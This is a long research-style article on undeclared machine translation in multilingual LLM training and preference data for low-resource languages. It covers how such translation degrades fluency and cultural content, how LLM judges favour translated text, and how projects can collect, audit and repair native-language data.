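Zhang, Basirat and Elliott translated 20,000 English prompts and answers into six languages. They trained some models to imitate the translated answers. For DPO, they translated only the prompts, had the model write 64 answers to each, and used a reward model trained on English preferences to choose a better and a worse answer. They tested the results with questions on reading, knowledge, common sense and correct language use.

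Training EuroLLM-9B to imitate translated Italian answers lowered its average Italian score by 7.6 points, while training it to imitate the original English answers lowered the score by 4.7. DPO on the model's own Italian answers raised it by 3.6. Imitating translated answers gave lower scores than imitating English ones in five of the six languages, all except French. On open-ended questions, other language models used as judges favoured the DPO version over the original EuroLLM-9B in four smaller languages (Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh).

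The researchers explain that DPO depends on the difference between two answers, which can remain informative even when translation adds faults to both. The table's first row gives the same argument. But their DPO answers were not translations, so the experiment supports this argument only indirectly. They also did not have people rate the fluency of the results.

To test how much the judge matters, Samuel and colleagues repeated their on-policy training with eight language models as judges, whose own fluency scores in Norwegian ranged from 39.0 to 84.2. The trained models all scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and their scores had almost no correlation with the judges' fluency (0.07). The judges scored general quality and were not instructed to reward fluency.

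A model that starts out fluent and learns only from its own answers can therefore stay fluent even if the judge ignores naturalness, though such a judge gives it no reason to write more naturally. The method also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point. The result is less reassuring for a language in which no model yet writes fluently, or for a dataset that mixes native answers with translations.

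### Why concealment adds harm

A developer who knows which answers are translations can limit the damage. In the example with 300 mixed pairs, they could remove all 300, give them less weight, or keep 100 pairs with each verdict so that s stays near 0. Balancing the verdicts would be a mistake if readers do prefer one kind of answer, but the developer could check this by asking readers to compare some of the pairs again. If the translations are labeled as native, the developer can't do any of this because they can't tell the 300 mixed pairs from the other 700.

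Filtering by an automatic measure can sometimes replace the missing labels. Li and colleagues removed the 20% of their training examples with the highest perplexity, which improved both naturalness and estimated translation quality. Removing up to 40% continued to improve naturalness, but removing too many harmed both. In Zulu or Sindhi, where translations may have lower perplexity than native answers, the same filter could remove the native answers and keep the translations.

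Testing can also hide the problem. Suppose the developer holds back some of the mixed pairs as a test set, and the judges chose the translation in two thirds of these too. A reward model that always favours the translation will match the judges' choices 67% of the time, while one that always favours native writing will match them 33% of the time. The developer would probably discard the second model, even though native readers outside the project might prefer its choices.

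Written reference answers can cause the same problem. If they come from the annotator pool that supplied the training data, a test that rewards similarity to them will also reward the same translated wording. The developer would see the score rise during training and conclude that the model was becoming more native-like. An independent test set is therefore more useful than a larger one from the same annotators.

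### Models that favour translated text

A developer who lacks native readers may ask a language model to judge fluency instead. Evidence from 2026 suggests this can make the problem worse.

Kunz and colleagues tested 16 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters on their 600 Swedish subtitle sentences. Each sentence has one translation by a human, one by the older system OPUS-MT and one by GPT-5. The researchers compared the translations by average log-probability per token, which corrects for length, and counted how often the human version scored higher.

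Nine of the 16 models scored the human version higher than the OPUS-MT translation less than half the time. The largest Gemma model had the best rate, at 58.33%. That is a poor result, because the researchers had chosen sentences that OPUS-MT translated awkwardly, and a Swedish reader would presumably pick the human version in most cases.

All 16 models favoured GPT-5's machine translations over the human versions, which they chose only 40% to 47% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because an annotator found GPT-5's version equally acceptable in about 40% of cases and better in 6%.

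Showing the models the English sentence made matters worse. When they saw it without any of the preceding dialogue, all 16 favoured OPUS-MT over the human translator. The strongest models preferred OPUS-MT especially often where its translation was too literal, but they rejected grammatical mistakes and missing words more easily. These figures are based on the models' probabilities, and a model asked directly which sentence sounds better might answer differently.

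Zhang and colleagues did ask models for direct verdicts. For their main test, they chose ten high-resource, ten medium-resource and ten low-resource languages, with Zulu and Pashto among the last group, and used 200 items in each. GPT-4o had to choose between a human-written text and a version that NLLB had translated into another language and back. The two versions had nearly the same length, and GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders. The researchers counted only the pairs for which it made the same choice both times:

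bias severity = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

If a judge is consistent on 160 pairs and chooses the machine version in 96 of them, the severity is 0.6. GPT-4o's bias was slight in high-resource languages and much greater in low-resource ones. It tended to choose texts whose internal representation was closer to that of English, and texts that were easier to predict from an English translation. These correlations don't establish why it preferred those texts.

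The proposed correction, DIBJudge, trains a judge to ignore closeness to English and predictability. It splits the judge's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Training pushes information about these two features into the first part, and the judge bases its verdict on the second. Training also penalises overlap between the parts and compresses the second so that it keeps little beyond what is necessary for the verdict.

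In one comparison, bias severity was 0.247 after ordinary training and 0.083 with DIBJudge. On a test of preference judgments in 23 languages, the DIBJudge version of Qwen3-8B was 91.4% accurate, compared with 88.6% for another judge built from the same model and training data.

The method looks useful, but its severity scores need careful interpretation. A severity of 0.5 means no overall preference, so the judge that scored 0.247 already chose the human version in about three quarters of its consistent verdicts. The measure also counts every choice of the machine version as bias, even when that version is just as good. Some of the human texts are themselves translations. In a published Chinese example, the machine version replaces everyday words with literary ones, so some verdicts may reflect style more than translation.

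Even so, a judge with this bias would be risky in a low-resource project. Given a native answer and an undeclared translation, it would tend to prefer the translation, and DPO on such pairs would teach the model to write like translated text.

### When translated data helped or seemed harmless

Chen, Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of native and translated training answers in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024). They trained eight models on Aya answers in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same number of English Aya answers translated into each language by Google Translate or by Command R, a language model.

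Models trained on native answers usually scored higher than models trained on translated ones on tests written in Russian or Chinese, and on a reading test that people had translated from English. Scores on translated maths problems and translated multiple-choice questions showed no consistent difference. When two language models graded answers to open-ended questions, native training had a clear advantage only when the questions were translated and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

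None of these tests could reliably have detected a loss of fluency. A model can solve a maths problem or answer a multiple-choice question correctly even if it writes awkward Russian, and a reading test mostly measures whether it can find the right passage. The open-ended test could have shown a difference, but it had only 50 questions of each kind per language and relied on model judges, which may not penalise translationese.

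The two sets of answers also differed in content. Chen and colleagues found that native answers translated into another language and back made better training data than answers translated from English, so missing local knowledge may have mattered more than faulty wording. Any undeclared translations among Aya's native answers would also have narrowed the measured gap.

Translated text can help when there is very little other text. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz cites gains for less-resourced languages that came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. The added text can improve a model's vocabulary and knowledge even if it makes the model's style less natural.

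The results of Kunz's own experiment in that study depended on the test. Kunz trained small English models from scratch, some on native text and others on text translated from 24 languages. With 100 megabytes of training text each, the model trained on translations from Swedish scored 67.7% on a grammar test and the native model scored 67.1%. On native web text, however, the native model had lower perplexity, at 29.1 against 38.2. It had an advantage there because its training text came from the same collection, but it also had lower perplexity on text from Wikibooks, at 19.1 against 21.4.

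The Norwegian study also had a favourable result for translated answers. Native readers preferred the model trained on them to Mistral Nemo, a multilingual chatbot, in 87.5% of comparisons. The translated answers had not erased what the model learned from a large amount of Norwegian text. Developers should probably choose a model trained on a large amount of text in the language and then on translated answers over one with little knowledge of the language.

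Detecting a smaller difference takes more readers and answers. If readers prefer the native-trained model in 60% of comparisons that don't end in a tie, a project needs about 200 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level. If a third of all comparisons end in ties, as in Norwegian, the project needs about 300 pairs of answers.

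## Effects on cultural content

An answer can be fluently worded without having local content, and vice versa. Undeclared translation always affects the wording, but its effect on the content depends on who wrote the English version and what they wrote about.

| | Composed in Yoruba | Machine-translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Local content | A speaker from Osogbo writes in Yoruba about the town's yearly festival for the river goddess Osun. | The same speaker describes the festival in English and pastes the description into a translation tool. |
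| Imported content | A fluent speaker who has worked in Texas explains in Yoruba how to fill in an American tax form. | An annotator asks a chatbot about the tax form in English and translates the reply. |

If a Yoruba speaker who knows the Osun-Osogbo festival well describes it in English, machine translation into Yoruba will probably preserve the date, the route to the river and the order of events, but much of the wording will be lost. For example, the young woman who leads the procession has a one-word title, Arugbá. If the speaker writes "the maiden who carries the offering", the system may translate it as a phrase that nobody in Osogbo uses.

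An explanation of a tax form written by a native speaker in fluent Yoruba may be useful to a Yoruba speaker in Texas, but a model learns nothing from it about life in Osogbo. A project that checks only whether answers were translated would accept thousands of answers like this.

### Fluent stories with little local content

The best evidence that the two qualities are separate comes from Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with many speakers but little language technology. Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, compared several ways of producing five-sentence stories. For one set, they translated Indonesian stories with Google Translate. A native speaker then corrected the errors and substituted local names, buildings and food, and a second speaker checked the result. Native speakers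 wrote another set from scratch on 12 topics such as food, weddings and farming, and chatbots, including GPT-4o, wrote further sets on the same topics.

Two native speakers rated a sample of 50 stories. A story counted as culturally relevant only if both of them said so.

| Stories | Fluency out of 5, Sundanese | Culturally relevant, Sundanese | Fluency out of 5, Javanese | Culturally relevant, Javanese |
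|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-edited machine translations | 5.0 | 14% | 5.0 | 18% |
| Written by native speakers | 5.0 | 96% | 5.0 | 66% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.2 | 96% | 4.5 | 68% |

Careful post-editing made the translations as fluent as native writing, but most still had little to do with Javanese or Sundanese life, because giving a character a Javanese name doesn't change what happens in the story.

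Translation explains only part of the gap, because the native writers had cultural topics to write about, while the translated stories were selected at random. But Indonesian shares a good deal of culture with both languages, so stories translated from English might have scored even lower.

Local content does not prove that a native speaker wrote the text. When given local topics and a few examples, GPT-4o matched the native writers on cultural relevance, though its stories were less fluent and only 80% of the Sundanese ones passed a check for correctness.

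### What drops out when an answer starts in English

Cultural content is often lost first in the choice of topic, because annotators who work from English prompts or a chatbot's suggestions tend to write about whatever those cover. *WAON* (2025), a study of Japanese image captions, gives some idea of the scale. It found that captions from Japanese sources mention Japanese cultural concepts 5 to 12 times as often as captions translated from English.

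Forms of address depend on information that an English draft may not contain, as with the two Yoruba pronouns for the grandmother. Singh and colleagues explain that these choices reflect factors such as age, profession and seniority, so they left the choices to Aya's volunteers, who could follow the norms of their own communities.

Kinship terms cause similar trouble. Yoruba has one word for an older sibling, "ẹ̀gbọ́n", and another for a younger one, "àbúrò", and neither shows the sibling's sex. English "brother" shows sex but not relative age. A tool translating "my brother will fetch her" has to guess whether the brother is older or younger, or use "arákùnrin", which doesn't express relative age.

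Distinctions between specialised words can be lost when an answer is written in English and then translated. One of the native-written Sundanese stories is about "ngarambét", the weeding of a rice field, and uses separate names for the weeding thirty days after planting and the weeding at fifty days. If an annotator writes only "weeding" in English, a translation tool can't recover which one was meant.

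Proverbs may never reach the translation tool if the writer leaves them out of the English text. Someone writing in Yoruba about cooperation between generations might say that a child's hand cannot reach the shelf and an elder's cannot enter the gourd, but in English the same person may write "young and old should help each other". Even if they include a proverb, the tool may translate it badly. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models translated geographic and ecological terms well but struggled with expressions whose meaning is symbolic or tied to the language. Sometimes a model had the relevant cultural knowledge but failed to use it in the translation.

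Verse loses its form when it is summarised and translated. In Telugu, a language of southern India, a Sathakam is a collection of about a hundred short verses, usually in a fixed metre and often with a refrain. Singh and colleagues describe the genre as an integral part of Telugu education, and say that chatbots able to translate into Telugu have little or no understanding of it. Aya's Telugu volunteers included as many Sathakams as they could find. An annotator who summarised one in English and translated the summary into Telugu would keep the moral but lose the verse form. A judge who compared a genuine verse with a prose paraphrase in English translation might see two versions of the same advice.

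The least visible loss is the assumption that the reader is local. A description of the Osun festival written in English may begin by explaining that Osogbo is a town in Nigeria, while a reader in the next town wants to know which roads will close. *CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) gives evidence that much of this shared knowledge is hard to find in writing. Native Arabic speakers knew the answers to all the questions they saw about Arab social norms and 90% of those about everyday common sense. But when the researchers searched for such questions on Google and scored the best of the top ten pages from 1 to 10, the average was only 2.31 for social norms and 2.96 for common sense. A chatbot that learned mainly from the web may therefore miss what local people find too obvious to write down.

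### A chatbot's idea of a good reply

Translated preference data can also import ideas about what a good answer looks like. In an invented example, a Yoruba speaker asks how to reply to an uncle who wants to borrow money. A chatbot's English answer might recommend a direct refusal, list four tips for setting boundaries and end by suggesting a financial adviser. A native writer might instead draft a message with a respectful greeting, a question about the uncle's household and a refusal that is clear but unstated.

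A judge who reads both answers in English translation can see that they differ in structure, but would miss a difference in pronouns. However, the judge may apply English conventions, by which the list looks clear and the message evasive, and so give the opposite label from a native reader.

When native readers and judges reading English favour opposite styles equally strongly, their labels cancel out if the two groups are the same size, and the reward model learns no preference between the styles. If the judges reading English outnumber the native readers, the model learns to favour the imported style.

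Researchers do not seem to have measured this effect in low-resource preference data. Yoruba speakers may differ about the uncle, and some will want the list. A project can find out by asking people who read the originals, as long as it doesn't instruct them which answer to prefer. Singh and colleagues asked Aya's volunteers, when in doubt about formality, to imagine the voice they would expect a language model to have. Volunteers who got their idea of that voice from English chatbots could have used it in answers they wrote themselves.

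### Native judgments on cultural questions

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing cultural preferences directly, though in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, which are all well resourced. They collected questions on topics such as local foods, opinions, social norms, common sense, and proverbs or slang. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers ranked the answers by cultural appropriateness and rated them from 1 to 10. The best and worst answers to each question formed a pair for DPO.

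For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on translations of UltraFeedback, a general-purpose English preference dataset. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to 150 new cultural questions per language against human reference answers.

| Model | Arabic: before | Arabic: translated pairs | Arabic: native judgments | Chinese: before | Chinese: translated pairs | Chinese: native judgments |
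|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

Native judgments gave the higher score in seven of the eight comparisons. In Arabic the advantage was at most 0.22 points, and the translated pairs also improved every model. Unlike UltraFeedback's questions, the native set's questions resembled the test questions, so the experiment can't separate the value of native judges from the value of cultural topics.

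A second experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and varied which culture they were about. Llama did worst on questions about the local culture when all its pairs were about foreign ones. Including local pairs raised its score from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, and an equal mixture of local and foreign pairs worked best. Topic appears to matter even when native speakers do all the judging, so a project with fluent annotators may still get weak results on local culture if they write mostly about American subjects.

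Preference training did little to help models that already lacked cultural knowledge. Mistral's score on Chinese entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after training on native judgments. If a model lacks local knowledge because it was trained on translated demonstrations, better preference data may not correct this.

Chatbots wrote most of the answers in this study, and nothing was concealed. The study supports using native judges for cultural questions, but it doesn't measure the harm from translated answers labeled as native.

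### Training on locally written text

Studies that changed the training text found larger effects. In *DaKultur*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) asked 63 Danish speakers to put questions about Danish culture to three versions of Llama 2 and accept or reject the answers. All three versions were instruction-tuned on machine-translated data. Participants accepted 14% and 15% of the answers from the two versions with no other Danish training, and 42% from the one first trained on ordinary Danish text.

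They usually rejected answers for being wrong or incomplete, and almost never for their language. Translated instructions were enough to make the models reply in Danish, but taught them little about Denmark. The translated instructions also did not erase what the third model had learned from native text, and the Norwegian model similarly stayed fluent despite the translated answers. The researchers did not train a version on native Danish instructions, so the study can't show how much was lost by using translated ones.

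In *WAON*, an image-recognition model's accuracy on Japanese culture fell from 87.8% to 76.8% as it trained on captions translated from English. Its accuracy on a general test closer to Western culture rose by 3.6 points, so a developer who used only that test would have seen an improvement. *MELLA* (2025), a study of image descriptions in low-resource languages, found that models trained on translated data rarely named culturally specific things in a picture. Training on native captions raised the rate several-fold without making the descriptions less fluent. Undeclared translations of English captions should have the same effect as declared ones, but these results may not apply to a chatbot's answers to questions.

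Editing translated data seems to recover only a little cultural content. *MIDB* (2025) describes a system that repairs and localises translated instructions and answers. Training a model on this system's output raised its accuracy on Arabic questions about everyday life from 15.03% to 16.85%.

Another approach is to start from text that already exists in the language. For the dataset in Köksal, Thaler and colleagues, in *MURI* (2025), the researchers worked backwards from answers to instructions:

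1. They took a document in the target language from Wikipedia or the web.
2. They translated it into English by machine.
3. A language model wrote an English instruction to which the document would be a good answer.
4. They translated the instruction back and paired it with the original document.

The dataset pairs native answers with machine-translated instructions, and its documentation makes this clear. It has more than 2.2 million pairs in 200 languages, including some from existing datasets. In open-ended tests, a model trained on it won 59% of comparisons with mT0, an earlier multilingual model, and lost 28%. The models' training data differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the native answers contributed.

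Answers taken from existing text can still be machine-translated if their sources are, as many articles in some small Wikipedias are. Encyclopaedia articles are also poor models for informal writing, such as messages to family. *LuxInstruct* (2025) pairs Luxembourgish answers with instructions in other languages to avoid translating the instructions, but it also depends on what people have already published.

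Two other results are suggestive but don't isolate the effect of translation on cultural content. In *MSQA* (2026), a test with natively written questions, a French-focused model answered 13.10% correctly, compared with 3.57% for a general multilingual model of the same size, but the models differed in much more than their share of native text. *InstructLR* (2025) reports that new training data for Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde worked better than machine-translated data. These are low-resource languages, but the tests measured general instruction following.

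### What the Global MMLU rankings measure

A widely quoted comparison concerns tests rather than training data. MMLU is an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28% of the 2,850 MMLU questions its annotators examined required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels.

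The researchers ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the culturally neutral ones and the culturally sensitive ones. They report that rankings moved by an average of 3.7 positions on the neutral questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones.

These figures are the total number of places moved by all 14 models in a language. If one model rises two places and two others fall one place each, the total is 4. The average model moved only about 0.3 places on the neutral questions and 0.5 on the sensitive ones. The totals listed for individual languages average 8.0 on the sensitive questions, slightly more than the reported 7.3.

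Part of the difference comes from the design. Neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive set is smaller, which makes its ranking more subject to chance, and it has far fewer science questions. The pattern also varies between languages. The totals for neutral and sensitive questions were 2 and 14 in Malagasy, 8 and 6 in Yoruba, and 4 and 4 in English, which involved no translation.

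The researchers didn't train any models, so the comparison is not direct evidence about undeclared translation. It does show that a translated exam is a poor test of local knowledge, because a Yoruba model could raise its score by learning American law.

In the same study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored much better on culturally sensitive Yoruba questions when a machine had translated them than when people had. Singh, Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models had learned their Yoruba largely from machine translations. They did not test this, and the human translations may have been harder. If they are right, undeclared machine translation in a test set would make models trained on translated text look better than they are.

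### Requests with no cultural content

Many requests have the same correct answer everywhere, such as "How many hearts does an octopus have?", an example Guo and colleagues give from Aya. They found that only 457 of Aya's 14,210 Arabic examples (3.2%) were culturally relevant, compared with 27% in Chinese and 18% in Japanese. Undeclared translation would therefore do little harm to the cultural content of most of the Arabic data, though it could still make the wording worse.

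Not every translated answer should be treated as a cultural loss, but cultural harm can be concentrated in a few items and hard to see in an average. A random sample of 100 Arabic answers would contain about three culturally relevant ones, so an auditor checking local content should pick out those items first.

It is also hard to tell from a question alone whether culture matters to the answer. Annotators marked an MMLU question about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business as needing cultural or similar knowledge. The phrase is American, although the economics is the same everywhere. The pronoun matters in the grandmother's message even though the message mentions no festival or proverb.

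### One annotator and a whole culture

A native writer's answer reflects one person's writing style and knowledge. Singh and colleagues warn that Aya's French data may contain much about France but little about French speakers in Québec, Togo or Senegal. The problem is worse where one or two volunteers wrote most of a language's data.

Native speakers also don't know everything about their own culture. In the study by Guo and colleagues, Arabic speakers knew the answers to only 20% of the questions about language, proverbs and slang, and Japanese speakers to 17% of those about cultural entities. In the Danish results, acceptance was slightly higher among younger participants and those from the capital region.

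Judges may still agree on which answer is better. When Guo and colleagues had additional native speakers rate a sample of the same answers, agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92). But only three people rated the Arabic answers, and Arabic is spoken in more than 20 countries, so their agreement doesn't show that readers in Morocco and Iraq would make the same choices.

A single annotator's work should be labelled as what it is, such as "written by one Zulu speaker from Durban", rather than as representative of Zulu culture. Translating an English answer replaces that speaker's view of local life with the assumptions of the English writer or chatbot, and it doesn't add the views of other Zulu speakers. If the annotator doesn't declare the translation, users of the data will mistake those assumptions for the annotator's own.

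## Collecting native data, and repairing data already collected

No study appears to have compared how many undeclared translations different collection methods let through in a low-resource language. The steps below therefore rely on related work, mostly in better-resourced languages, and some rest on little more than arithmetic or common sense.

### Collection, step by step

The first step is recruiting speakers, which works best through people who already know them. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) notes that annotators on sites such as Mechanical Turk rarely communicate directly with researchers. A teacher, radio presenter or language association can introduce people whose command of the language others will vouch for. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach in its plan for testing translation into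 two dialects of Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola. It would draw 5 to 10 raters per dialect from about 40 speakers who already volunteer with the project, accepting fewer academic credentials to get more native speakers.

The main drawback is the time required. Marivate lists licences and frameworks, such as the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, that are meant to let communities keep control of their language data, but warns that putting them in place takes a lot of time and trust. Friends may also be reluctant to report one another, so at least one reviewer should come from outside their group.

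Applicants should then take a test in which they write their own text instead of translating. Two short answers written during a live call are enough for a fluent reader to judge. The test takes the applicant and the reader perhaps an hour each. The closest evidence comes from Mechanical Turk, where copied translations were much rarer among workers with a language qualification.

The project should write its instructions and prompts in the target language too, because English prompts encourage workers to draft in English. This takes a fluent writer a few days. No study isolates the effect of the prompt's language, but the wording of a rule does matter. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asking workers to summarise a text "in your own words" was the least effective measure tested and had no clear effect on their use of language models. The instructions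 should therefore name the forbidden tools. They should also tell judges to read the originals and reward natural language.

Prompts also don't have to be text. An annotator might describe a photograph of a market stall, reply to a recorded message from an aunt, or explain how people in the village share irrigation water. The stories that Javanese and Sundanese writers wrote from local topics had far more local content than the translated stories.

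Pictures make cheating only slightly harder. In the crowd-work experiment, showing the text as an image lowered the estimated use of language models from 27.6% to 21.5%, and blocking copy and paste lowered it to 24.1%. The margins of error overlap, and chatbots can now read images. Photographs also need permissions, and recordings may need transcription. A dataset built only from local scenes would lack the questions about tax and medicine that users will ask.

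Projects should pay contributors by the hour rather than by the item. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), freelancers said they took large, urgent, badly paid orders as tacit permission to use AI. One called a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday "a clear green light for AI". Hourly pay removes that signal, but the project then bears the cost of slow work and has to trust or check the reported hours. No trial has tested whether hourly pay reduces undeclared machine translation.

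Capping each annotator's share of the answers at, say, 30% limits the damage if one annotator translates everything. But a 30% cap requires at least four annotators, and would have made Aya's Zulu and Sindhi data impossible to collect. A project with one or two annotators can only state their shares openly.

Finally, a second speaker should review the answers. Reviewers need training, as *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) illustrates. Three people rated 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. The two trained raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The third rater, an untrained native speaker, had a kappa of at most 0.13 with either of them. Comparing average scores would have hidden this disagreement, because the native speaker's average for accuracy was 3.64 out of 5, close to one trained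 rater's 3.84.

People use rating scales differently, so the native speaker was not necessarily wrong. Reviewers should first rate the same 20 or so answers and discuss their differences. Asking them to mark the phrases that sound translated is also more useful than asking for a score.

### Three policies on machine translation

A ban on translation tools is the easiest policy to write, but it can exclude some of the best speakers. A farmer in her sixties may speak richer Sindhi than anyone else on the project but have typed it only in short messages, so she relies on a translation tool for spelling. Under a ban she may leave, or keep using the tool secretly, and the annotators who remain will tend to be younger and more schooled. Dictation or a typist would let her take part without translation. A ban also needs enforcement, as the copying by professional translators for FLORES-101 showed.

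The second policy permits machine translation if annotators declare it. The most common practice among the freelancers was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two thirds of the freelancers believed clients could usually recognise AI use, while clients rated their own confidence at 3.11 out of 5. A project should therefore include a required field in every submission asking whether the annotator used machine translation. Some people will still not admit it. In the crowd-work experiment, the most reliable signs identified 31 workers as using a language model, but only 11 of them said they had.

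Hwang and colleagues also found that workers most often misread policies that allowed AI for some tasks, because workers and clients disagreed about which tasks counted as minor. Examples are clearer than categories, so a policy could specify that annotators may look up a word in a dictionary but may not translate a sentence.

Asking annotators to declare translations fails if declared translations pay less than native answers. Suppose a native answer earns $4 and a declared translation $2. An annotator who hides a translation receives $4, or nothing if caught. If the project catches a fraction p of hidden translations, hiding one earns 4 × (1 − p) dollars on average, which is more than $2 whenever p is below 50%. Paying the same hourly rate for both kinds of work reduces this incentive, though an annotator could still claim 20 minutes for a translation that took eight.

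Annotators who declare AI use risk being judged harshly as well as losing money. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers expected evaluators to mark them down for relying on AI, and they did the same to others when they became the evaluators. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model. The penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no penalty for disclosure among reviewers of computer code, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code themselves. A project can help by hiding declarations of AI use from reviewers and never counting them against the annotator.

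The third policy is a separate, paid post-editing task. The project produces the machine translations itself and pays annotators to correct them at the same hourly rate as for writing. It then knows which tool produced each draft and can keep the raw output. Annotators who find writing hard also have an honest way to earn money. However, the project must manage two kinds of work, and some people may still use translation in the writing task.

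For most projects, the best approach is probably to ban machine translation in the writing task and run a separate post-editing task alongside it. This gives the clearest labels and relies least on annotators admitting that they used machine translation, although nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

### What translation providers allow

A project that permits or offers post-editing has to choose a tool whose terms allow its output to be used for training models. That rules out the commercial services on OLDI's list, including DeepL, Claude and Gemini.

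Owning a translation does not always include the right to train a model on it. Under DeepL's *Previous Terms & Conditions*, an earlier version of its contract for businesses, the customer keeps all rights in the text and DeepL claims no copyright. But without written permission, the customer may not use the output to train a machine translation algorithm or to create a similar product whose main purpose is to provide services based on machine learning. A chatbot could well fall under the second restriction.

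The customer also may not let third parties use the output in these ways. An annotator who pastes a DeepL translation into an answer may therefore breach a contract that the project never signed. A lawyer would have to determine whether the project is also liable. Relabelling the answer as machine-translated makes the dataset's labels more accurate but doesn't supply the missing permission. A safer choice is an openly available system whose licence permits training, and the project should save a dated copy of that licence.

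### Estimating how much of a dataset is translated

When a project suspects data it already has, it should retest a random sample from each annotator before repairing anything. A standard formula corrects the share of flagged answers for the test's errors:

translated share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The earlier hypothetical test detects 80% of translations and wrongly flags 10% of native answers. If it flags 55 of 200 answers (27.5%), the estimated share of translations is (0.275 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 25%. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be from 16% to 34%. If the test's false alarm rate is actually 20%, the estimate drops to 12.5%. The project therefore needs to measure the detection rate on known translations and the false alarm rate on answers that similar annotators wrote under observation.

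The share of affected pairs can be higher than the share of translated answers. If a quarter of the answers are translations, scattered at random, about 44% of pairs contain at least one (1 − 0.75²).

The project should also check the verdicts separately from the answers, by having trusted readers judge a sample of pairs again in the original language without seeing the old verdicts. If two readers agree with each other on 80% of pairs but with the old verdicts on only 60%, the old judging was poor, though not necessarily because the judges read the pairs in English. The answers may still be good, and if so the project can keep them and replace only the verdicts.

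### Deleting, relabelling, down-weighting or post-editing

Suppose 250 of 1,000 answers are translations, and the same test flags 200 of them along with 75 native answers.

Deleting every flagged answer leaves 725 answers, of which 50 (6.9%) are translations. It also discards 75 native answers, perhaps all from people who write formally. That loss is acceptable for a test set, or for a language with plenty of other data.

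Relabelling costs almost nothing. An annotator's admission justifies the label "machine-translated" or "post-edited", but a flag justifies only "origin uncertain".

Down-weighting keeps the flagged answers but reduces their influence by multiplying each one's training loss by a number below 1. One possible weight is the chance that a flagged answer is native, here 75 / 275, or 0.27. Translations would then carry about 13% of the total weight instead of 25%. This weight is a guess, so a developer should train models with several different weights and have native readers judge them.

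Post-editing suits answers with sound content and awkward wording. Some of the machine's style remains afterward, as Toral found, and post-editing rarely adds local content, as the Javanese and Sundanese stories showed. An answer built on foreign assumptions needs to be rewritten from scratch. A pair with a post-edited answer also needs to be judged again, since the edit may have changed which answer is better.

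### Preference pairs made from post-edits

Post-editing also produces preference data if the project keeps the raw translations. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that an editor who changes a translation has judged the new version better than the old one, so nobody has to be asked which they prefer. WMT encourages contributors who post-edit to release the original machine translations too, partly for this use.

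*CAPO* builds its training data this way. The prompt is a request to translate an English sentence, the post-edited version is the preferred answer, and the raw machine translation is the rejected one. For example, one English sentence describes how the Patriots condemned a man "as a coward and turncoat". The machine left "Turncoat" in the German sentence, and the editor replaced it with "Verräter" ("traitor"). The two versions are otherwise identical, so the pair isolates that one correction.

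The training set had 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight well-resourced languages. GPT-4-Turbo then scored the trained model's answers to general chatbot questions in seven languages. The average score was 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.03 before training and 7.09 after ordinary DPO. The German score fell from 7.43 to 7.07, although the training set included German pairs. These results suggest that pairs from translation can help with other tasks, but not reliably.

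CAPO's formula can go wrong on short answers. It adds the ratio of the two answers' log-probabilities to the usual difference between them. Log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is larger when the preferred answer is the less likely one. With the published settings, the formula as printed would push the model toward the rejected answer if both log-probabilities were about equal and between −20 and 0, which is possible for a two-line message. Ordinary DPO doesn't have this problem.

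#### Where the pairs fail even for translation

If the editor changes nothing, the two answers are identical and always get equal rewards, so a model learns nothing from the pair. This was true of 56.7% of the Russian examples that Berger and colleagues used and 6.4% of the German ones. A German example printed in *CAPO* has the same fault. A project should remove such pairs.

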